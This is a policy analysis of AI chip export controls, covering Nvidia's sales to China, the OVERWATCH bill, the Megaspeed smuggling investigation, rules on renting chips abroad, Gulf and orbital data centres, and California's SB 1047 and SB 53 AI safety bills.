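Nvidia mainly argues that the controls help Huawei, the Chinese technology company whose Ascend chips compete with its own. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can then use its protected home market to expand production, improve its designs and eventually sell abroad. Sacks adds that the United States keeps some leverage over Chinese AI as long as it runs on American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that delays would also help Huawei, and quotes Sacks's warning that Huawei will fill orders while American companies are still doing paperwork. American chipmakers would also lose revenue that they could spend on research.

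The best answer to Nvidia's argument is that Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, argues that China has trouble reproducing advanced American chips because export controls restrict the equipment needed to manufacture them. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China won't bring it many more sales. Fedasiuk argues that Nvidia's sales in China could instead speed up Huawei's expansion abroad, because each American chip sold there frees a Huawei chip for export.

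Beijing also protects Huawei regardless of what Washington does. In 2025 it told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, and it has reportedly made some of them buy domestic chips alongside American ones. A senior Chinese semiconductor official said in January that importing Nvidia's chips would not weaken China's determination to develop its own.

These answers are strongest in the short run. Over ten years, Huawei could use the profits from a protected market to pay for factories and better equipment, which might remove the limit on production. Much depends on whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips freely. The sponsors of the next export bill evidently considered this unsettled, because their text ordered the director of national intelligence to assess it.

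### Treating chips like arms

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced that bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on 18 December 2025, ten days after the H200 announcement. Under existing law, the Commerce Department can approve a chip sale without asking Congress. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require the department to send the application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale to China or another country of concern. The submission would list the buyer, the number of chips and the conditions of sale, and explain how officials would keep the chips from helping the buyer's military. Congress could block the sale within that time by passing a joint resolution.

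Mast's committee approved a stricter version in January by 42 votes to 2. Under it, Congress would review sales of the H200 and similar chips, while the Commerce Department would have to refuse all sales of more powerful ones, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. To stop companies from designing around the limits, as Nvidia had with the H20, the ban also covered many less powerful chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. The bill would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. It kept the exemption for trusted American companies, so cloud providers could still have received the licensing relief that had attracted them to the GAIN AI Act.

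The Commerce Department answers to an elected president, so voters already have some control over chip exports. OVERWATCH would add a democratic check by giving Congress a say in decisions that the president can now make, and reverse, alone. The administration banned the H20 in April 2025, allowed it a few months later and then approved the H200. A company that wanted the policy changed had to persuade only the president, but to sell a chip banned by statute it would have to persuade Congress to change the law. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority.

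Congress's power to block individual sales would be limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have 56 senators in January and at least 259 seats in the House. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

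Arms sales have followed the same procedure since 1976. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to stop them, and none has succeeded. Khawam explains that Congress has had more influence through informal talks. The State Department usually consults the committees 20 to 40 days before giving formal notice, and generally holds back if a senior member objects. He doubts that the same habit would develop under an administration that opposes OVERWATCH. Even without these talks, formal notice would give journalists and voters a chance to object before the chips left.

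Khawam also argues that the outright ban could last long after the reasons for it had gone, whereas a review process can adapt. Supporters of a ban answer that review gives too much power to a president who wants to sell. The version of the ban in the December 2026 defence bill would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months.

Before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days. Their posts used similar wording, and two contained the same typo. Several of the influencers had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has established whether anyone paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. If a company did pay for them, it was trying to influence legislators through the public while hiding its role, which is less open than hiring lobbyists.

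### The defence bill in December 2026

The Senate's version of OVERWATCH went into the next defence bill in July 2026. In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove it, according to Asianet Newsable, citing *Politico*. They also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

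The companies' position weakened in November. Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Republican leaders who had let the GAIN AI Act die now supported tighter controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put all three measures in the final defence bill.

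None of the three was law on 5 December. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, and then either Trump had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, although this year's had stalled in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Trump may find the bill hard to veto because he wants the military spending. He has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so for now the bill's restrictions on those chips would mostly hold him to his own policy.

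The bills may divide cloud providers' interests too. Microsoft might welcome a licence exemption but dislike tracking requirements on chips in its foreign data centres. Hindustan Times names Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that the measures could hurt as they build abroad. Cloud providers' support for the GAIN AI Act is therefore weak evidence of whether they would support export controls that brought them no advantage.

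Nvidia has already conceded on chip tracking. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own software, which can report chip locations for government audits. Hirschman expected owners who cannot leave to make this kind of concession.

Nvidia might lose little from OVERWATCH at first, since it has stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue there. It would lose more if relations with Beijing improved, because a president who wanted to let Nvidia sell its best chips to China would have to wait for the ban to end or ask Congress to lift it.

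## AI data centres in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and orbit

Nvidia could not get round American export law by selling its chips from Singapore instead of California. A cloud provider might hope to avoid the law by building a data centre abroad and renting out the chips without shipping them to the customer. Whether this escapes democratic control depends on where the data centre is, where its owner has its headquarters and where the customer comes from, which can be three different countries.

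The host country's government can refuse a data centre permits, tax it or cut off its power. The owner's home government can give orders about data centres in any country. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, point out that the US Cloud Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to data that American companies hold in any country, and that China's intelligence law probably has a similar effect. The customer's nationality also matters, because American export law restricts who may use advanced chips, even abroad.

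| Arrangement | Building | Owner | Customer | The American government's main means of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American provider serving a Chinese company from Malaysia | Malaysia | United States | China | Orders to the owner, rules on the chips |
| Malaysian provider serving the same company | Malaysia | Malaysia | China | Rules on the chips, blacklisting the owner |
| American developer renting in Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | United States | Licences for the chips, orders to the customer |
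| American satellite carrying AI chips | None | United States | Any country | Launch and radio licences, orders to the owner |

A company that builds a data centre in Malaysia instead of Texas does not have to deal with the Texas governor, county commissioners or neighbours. It is still subject to American federal law and must also deal with the Malaysian government.

### Renting chips that one may not buy

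The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited.

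A Chinese AI company could therefore train a model in Malaysia, on chips that a provider there had bought lawfully, and take home the weights without any chips entering China. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) describes a company whose engineers reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres for this purpose.

American providers wanted this business too. Oracle agreed to lease computing capacity in Southeast Asia to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, for $7 billion over five years. That is $1.4 billion a year, enough to rent roughly 68,000 chips around the clock at the March 2026 price of about $2.35 per chip per hour. Oracle cancelled the deal after Trump administration officials raised concerns, according to Hindustan Times. Oracle is based in the United States and does a lot of business with the federal government, so the officials may not have needed a rule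 to stop the deal.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Smuggling, unlike renting, puts the hardware itself in China. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of smuggling Nvidia's chips. The Singapore cloud company bought billions of dollars' worth of them. The investigation began in 2024, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in what is now a criminal investigation.

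The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American exports, which officials refuse by default. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had supported listing Megaspeed for months. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

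The department also listed six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand with links to Megaspeed. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in 2024 Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, which pledged its whole business as security. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. But an owner's address can be misleading, because a default on the loan could have given a Chinese company a claim on a business in Malaysia.

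Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on export controls at the National Security Council, thinks the listing will have no effect. Officials did not extend it to foreign-made chips (HeadTopics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026), and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The gap may be smaller than he suggests, because a separate rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Singapore is also continuing its own investigation.

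### What Huang conceded

Leaders of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that he had earlier said he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the problem lay among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers.

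Huang also disclosed that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections of its shipments. Servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

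Nvidia denies breaking export law or knowingly diverting chips, and Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. His wording became more cautious during the week. On Tuesday he stated in prepared remarks that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). On Thursday Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, that he had seen media reports raising more questions, and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

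It remains unclear who at Nvidia was supposed to catch this. Lawmakers said Huang had described Tim Teter, the general counsel, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has now created a chief compliance officer role. The House committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in Huang's interview, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). He had regularly deleted messages, including some to and from President Trump, and had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a large customer. He confirmed the $25 million gift towards the White House ballroom and said the White House had asked for it.

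Chips can therefore move beyond the reach of a democratic check even when their designer isn't trying to escape one. If Huang is right, Nvidia and the government both lost track of the chips after a few resales. But Nvidia itself can't move in the same way, and its chief executive still has to answer to Congress under oath, however many of its chips end up abroad.

### The November 2026 rule

In July 2025 the Commerce Department drafted curbs on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Sixteen months later, a few days after Huang temporarily resigned over the Megaspeed affair, BIS released a much broader rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, an unusual admission that other parts of the government had pushed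 it through.

One part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Shipments are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS every month. A Malaysian cloud provider therefore needs permission for chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without it. Hyperscalers had wanted the GAIN AI Act to include a similar exemption for trusted firms.

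The other part applies to data centres in every foreign country and depends on the customer. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that rents out more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any of 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent company.

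The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips would draw about one megawatt, at roughly 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. Oracle's lease to Tencent would have been about 90 times the limit.

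The drafters anticipated several ways round the limit. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share their workloads, so splitting the chips between sites does not help. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the limit by renting through a middleman that trains models for it. If a data centre's operator will not name its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator may need permission for chips it installed years ago if it starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

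Data centres that already rent significant computing power to companies from these countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. American ownership does not exempt them. An American hyperscaler can ship chips to Malaysia more easily than a local competitor can, but it cannot freely rent those chips to Tencent.

### Whether Congress has to act

BIS may not have had the power to issue the whole rule. It had earlier backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of American chips through cloud services. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new authority from Congress. The bill would remove the doubt about BIS's power, but it has not become law.

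Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports that three Republican committee chairmen urged Congress in November to pass the bill at once along with other export controls, and that lawmakers considered attaching such measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott cleared three measures for the defence bill on 3 December, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

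Without a statute, a cloud provider that wants Chinese customers back only has to persuade the White House, as Nvidia did over the H200. An administration acting alone can also tighten the rules unexpectedly. Trump has talked about restricting American companies' own data centres abroad, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear what policy might follow. Such a restriction would remove the hyperscalers' option of building elsewhere, which is their main threat against American states.

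### The influence of host governments

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to move American AI chips into or out of the country, Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. An analyst there thought the government was trying to avoid becoming a target of American export controls. In November 2026, shortly before the new American rule came out, the trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia is nonetheless one of the five countries in the American rule.

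To find out how much influence such governments have over who builds on their territory, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the data centres of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Their unit was the availability zone, a cluster of roughly one to three large data centres. In October 2023 they found 526 zones: 73 in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries or territories. American companies owned 219 of those 316.

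They then estimated the probability that a zone in one of the 37 places belonged to an American provider. In their preferred model, it is about 70 percent for a country with average trade and security ties. It rises to about 78 percent if the country's imports shift by one standard deviation towards the United States and away from China, and falls to about 61 percent if its record of military disputes shifts by one standard deviation towards conflict with the United States. Military alliances with the United States also raise the probability.

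Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and the host governments' own choices explain the pattern better than pressure from the United States and China. American and Chinese providers have fewer data centres in countries with which their own governments have clashed, whereas one might expect more if Washington and Beijing were using them to gain influence over opponents. A host with two groups of suppliers can also turn one away and still have a cloud industry, which it could not do if every large provider were American.

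The evidence for host governments' choices is indirect, because the model contains no measure of what those governments did. The same pattern would appear if American providers stayed out of hostile countries for fear of losing their property. The trade and security effects also lose their statistical significance when the model allows for other differences between countries, although they keep the same direction and a similar size. This is not surprising with only 37 places in the data.

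In October 2023, every availability zone the researchers counted in Malaysia was Chinese, but Microsoft and Google have since promised to invest billions there. The count also doesn't show how many AI chips each zone contains. The study is better evidence about the choice between American and Chinese suppliers than about a host country's power over companies already operating there.

### Campuses in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

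In the Gulf, a company close to the host government often owns the data centre and rents it to American companies. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it. Its chairman is the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. In Saudi Arabia, the sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Musk's xAI.

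American developers that rent data centres in these places have less fixed wealth there than if they owned them. If OpenAI left Abu Dhabi, it would lose computing capacity and perhaps owe rent, but G42 would be left with the building and power supply. Boix expected owners of immobile wealth to fear voters. G42 has little reason to fear them, because Abu Dhabi has no elected body that could stop the project, and residents cannot do what Texas voters did to Greg Abbott. American developers can therefore get computing capacity without facing voters who would live near it.

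Gulf data centre owners still need American permission to buy the chips they use. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Owners replace AI chips every few years, so the US government can ask for new concessions each time.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its conditions for exporting advanced chips to the Emirates in July 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the companies that can receive these chips there without a licence. The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. CoreWeave and Anthropic are not on the list. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that, they must either become "U.S.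 companies" or apply to stay on the list.

Approval does not override the restrictions on serving particular customers. An approved company in Abu Dhabi would still need a licence under the November rule to supply a Chinese company with more than the permitted amount of computing power.

The host country also benefited, because Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, are on the approved list. American voters' representatives therefore have no routine chance to object when those agencies acquire advanced chips. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS explained the change by citing the Emirates' support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. In the 2025 agreement, the Emirates had also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.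 A president's administration made these bargains with a monarchy, without a vote in Congress.

A Gulf government controls the land, the electricity and the rules on where data must stay, so it can ask for more as the campus grows, perhaps a share of the capacity for its own models or access for its security services. But its bargaining power is limited, because once G42 has paid for the buildings, the host has more to lose than its tenants if the chips stop coming.

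### War damage

War is a more immediate danger to data centres in the Gulf than any regulator. In March 2026, during the first days of the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted cloud services, and Amazon urged customers to move their work to other regions. Many could do so by copying data and restarting programs elsewhere, but Amazon could not move the buildings and had to repair them.

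The damaged sites were part of Amazon's ordinary cloud network, but AI campuses are bigger targets. The Emirates' lead over the United States in the Carnegie model was less than about 4.3 percent of a data centre's lifetime value before accounting for war. A one-in-24 chance that an attack would destroy an uninsured data centre soon after it opened would eliminate that lead.

### Data centres in orbit

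When Musk made his remark about space after the Texas vote, SpaceX had already asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio use in the United States, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. It made the request in January 2026. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025.

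Companies usually present sunlight as the main attraction of orbit, because solar panels in a suitable orbit can generate power almost continuously. But electricity is a minor expense for a data centre, so even free power would offset little of the cost of launching one. Google's researchers estimated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall from well over $1,000 a kilogram to about $200 before launching a data centre cost about as much as powering one on the ground. They thought this could happen by the mid-2030s. Satellites can also shed heat only by radiating it away, and technicians cannot visit them to replace failed chips.

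Avoiding delay could be a better reason to put data centres in orbit than saving on electricity, because delay hurts owners more than expensive electricity does, and no county can impose a moratorium there. A company would still have to wait for launches and radio licences, and astronomers and other satellite operators would have many reasons to object to a million satellites.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents any country from claiming territory in space, so an orbital data centre has no host government and its home government has more responsibility. Article VI requires states to authorise and continuously supervise their companies' activities in space. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Only a launching state can register it, meaning a country that launches the satellite, arranges the launch or provides the launch site.

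A company might look for a country with lenient rules, as shipowners do when they choose a flag. But the launching states are liable for damage the satellite causes, which gives a small country reason to hesitate. An American company also needs an American launch licence even if the rocket leaves from abroad, and any satellite operator needs the Federal Communications Commission's permission to serve customers in the United States. Moving data centres from Texas to orbit would put them beyond the reach of Texas politicians such as Gina Hinojosa, but would make SpaceX more dependent on federal agencies.

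American export rules may not cover renting out chips in orbit. The November rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, but American law does not treat launching an item into space as an export, so it is unclear whether an American company would need a licence to rent orbiting chips to a Chinese customer. Congress could close this gap with a short amendment, and the owner could not then bring the chips down and ship them elsewhere.

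## California's AI safety bills, from SB 1047 to SB 53

A company that rents out chips from Malaysia or from orbit may still have to obey American law, and a similar question arose in California over AI models. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, warned that it would drive AI companies out of the state, but nothing in the bill limited it to companies located there. The governor vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, a much lighter law that put no duties on the owners of large computing clusters.

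### What developers would have had to do

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed in August, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the operations threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, so the companies were arguing about products they had not yet built.

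Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a covered model against theft, build a way to shut it down and publish a safety plan, redacted where necessary, before training it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

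The bill also required developers to take reasonable care. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

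### Identifying customers and cutting them off

The bill set separate duties for operators of computing clusters, which it defined as sets of networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16-bit precision, which would draw roughly 130 megawatts. At full capacity, a cluster that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, although real training runs are slower.

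When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for, and to assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat the check each time the customer came back, and keep the records for seven years in case the attorney general asked for them. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not specify when the operator should shut them down.

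These duties would have given the state a second source of information, since cloud providers would have had records on developers that ignored the law and were unlikely to report themselves.

The penalties for operators were small: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. The 100-megawatt data centre in the Carnegie model earns $50,000 in about 11 minutes. Providers were more worried about losing business. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), with 13 other business groups, called the identification rules "industry-killing" and warned that customers would move away from American cloud providers. Such a move seems unlikely for the customers the rules covered, since few foreign providers could have offered them anything like 100,000 advanced chips.

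Groups other than cloud providers also disliked the customer-identification rules. EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, raised concerns about privacy. Anthropic (2024), in a letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee, asked legislators to delete the rules, arguing that they duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with how developers behave. It also asked them to remove a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. That section might have stopped providers from offering discounts to large customers, which would probably have cost the providers more than keeping records. Legislators removed the pricing section but kept customer identification.

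The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. By August this had become a 14-member consortium that would plan a state-owned cloud, preferably at the University of California, if the legislature provided the money. Although a public cloud would compete with the technology industry, the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress were among the opponents who complained in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that CalCompute had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study".

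### Where the companies stood

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists it among the supporters, but the heading of its 21 August letter to Wiener includes the word "OPPOSE" (OpenAI, 2024). (The paper also wrongly states that legislators removed the customer-identification rules, which are in section 22604 of the bill they passed.) OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security. It saw a role for states in matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and in helping to build data centres and power plants.

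Google and Meta also wrote to lawmakers against the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) quotes Google's prediction that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes much the same warning to Meta. The Markup also lists Microsoft among the companies that sent long letters.

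Meta objected mainly to the bill's treatment of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The bill would have kept the developer responsible for copies of its model and for versions that other people had modified cheaply. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor what customers do with it, but Meta cannot do that once it has given the weights away. In its letter, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

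Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047 as legislators amended it. In July it offered to support the bill only if they made all of its proposed amendments. They adopted many of these, including one abolishing a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It still disliked the customer-identification rules but thought the burden manageable.

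Elon Musk supported the bill. Chun and colleagues' table is a less reliable source because of its mistake about OpenAI, but its entry for Musk links to his own post. In March 2023, months before xAI released one of its own, he had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

No chip-industry association signed either the Chamber of Commerce's letter or the R Street coalition's. Chip designers may belong to the general technology groups that did sign. The bill imposed no duties on chip designers, so they had little reason to campaign against it themselves.

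Mobility explains these positions poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic, both San Francisco developers, relied mostly on other companies' data centres but disagreed about the final bill. Google and Microsoft, which owned data centres around the world, sided with OpenAI.

### Would leaving California have helped?

OpenAI predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but did not say that it would leave. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. The Chamber of Commerce expected investment to move to other technology hubs in the United States and abroad.

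Wiener replied that people in the industry had made the same prediction about California's 2018 privacy law. "We passed it. That did not happen", he told an audience of start-up founders. His example shows that such warnings can be wrong, but a privacy law is a different kind of burden, so it doesn't prove that nobody would have left over SB 1047.

Leaving California would not have exempted a company from SB 1047 as written. The bill defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model and an operator as anyone who ran a large enough cluster, and neither definition mentioned California. The bill would therefore have covered a company in Austin that trained its model in Tennessee. A start-up that moved to Texas to avoid the bill would have been covered again once it trained a large enough model.

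It is uncertain how much of this a court would have enforced. The Constitution limits states' power over commerce beyond their borders, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised that objection to later state bills, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. California's case would have been strong against a company that sold its model to Californians but weak against one with no business in the state. In practice, the bill would therefore have worked much like a rule for models sold in California, similar to how the European Union's AI Act covers models sold in Europe.

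| What the company does | Would SB 1047 still have applied? |
| --- | --- |
| Moves a developer's head office to Texas | Yes, as long as it sells in California |
| Trains its models in another state | Yes, as long as it sells in California |
| Stops offering its models in California | Doubtful, if it has no other business there |
| Rents a cluster in Texas to a Californian developer | Probably |
| Rents a cluster in Texas to a Texan developer | Doubtful |

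Of Lofgren's two possibilities, only withholding models would have let companies avoid the bill, and they would have given up customers in what Chun and colleagues describe as the world's fifth-largest economy. Cluster operators might have gained something from building outside California, but the biggest new clusters were already going to states such as Tennessee and Texas.

The threat to leave could still have worked if legislators believed it. They could see from the bill's definitions that moving would not exempt a developer, but they could not rule out that a founder who disliked California's attitude would start the next company in another state anyway.

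### The veto and the expert report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not give the risk of losing them as a reason. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

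After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise the state. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* traces parts of the next bill, SB 53, to the group's recommendations on transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

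Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies to SB 53 as well. The new law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of where people use them, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If the focus on large models had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The more obvious difference between the bills is that SB 53 required far less of the companies. Perhaps he thought a crude threshold did less damage when the duties attached to it were light.

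### What the legislature kept and dropped

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. In the table, "large developers" are those above the revenue threshold.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
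| Highest penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, for harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Damages | Attorney general may sue for them | No such provision |
| Safety plan | Must meet standards in the bill | Large developers write, publish and follow their own |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
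| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered by the general safety duties | Large developers also send the state regular risk summaries |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Shutting down a model | Developer must be able to do it | None |
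| Identifying cloud customers | Cluster operators must do it | None |
| Cutting off cloud customers | Cluster operators must be able to do it | None |
| CalCompute | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded |

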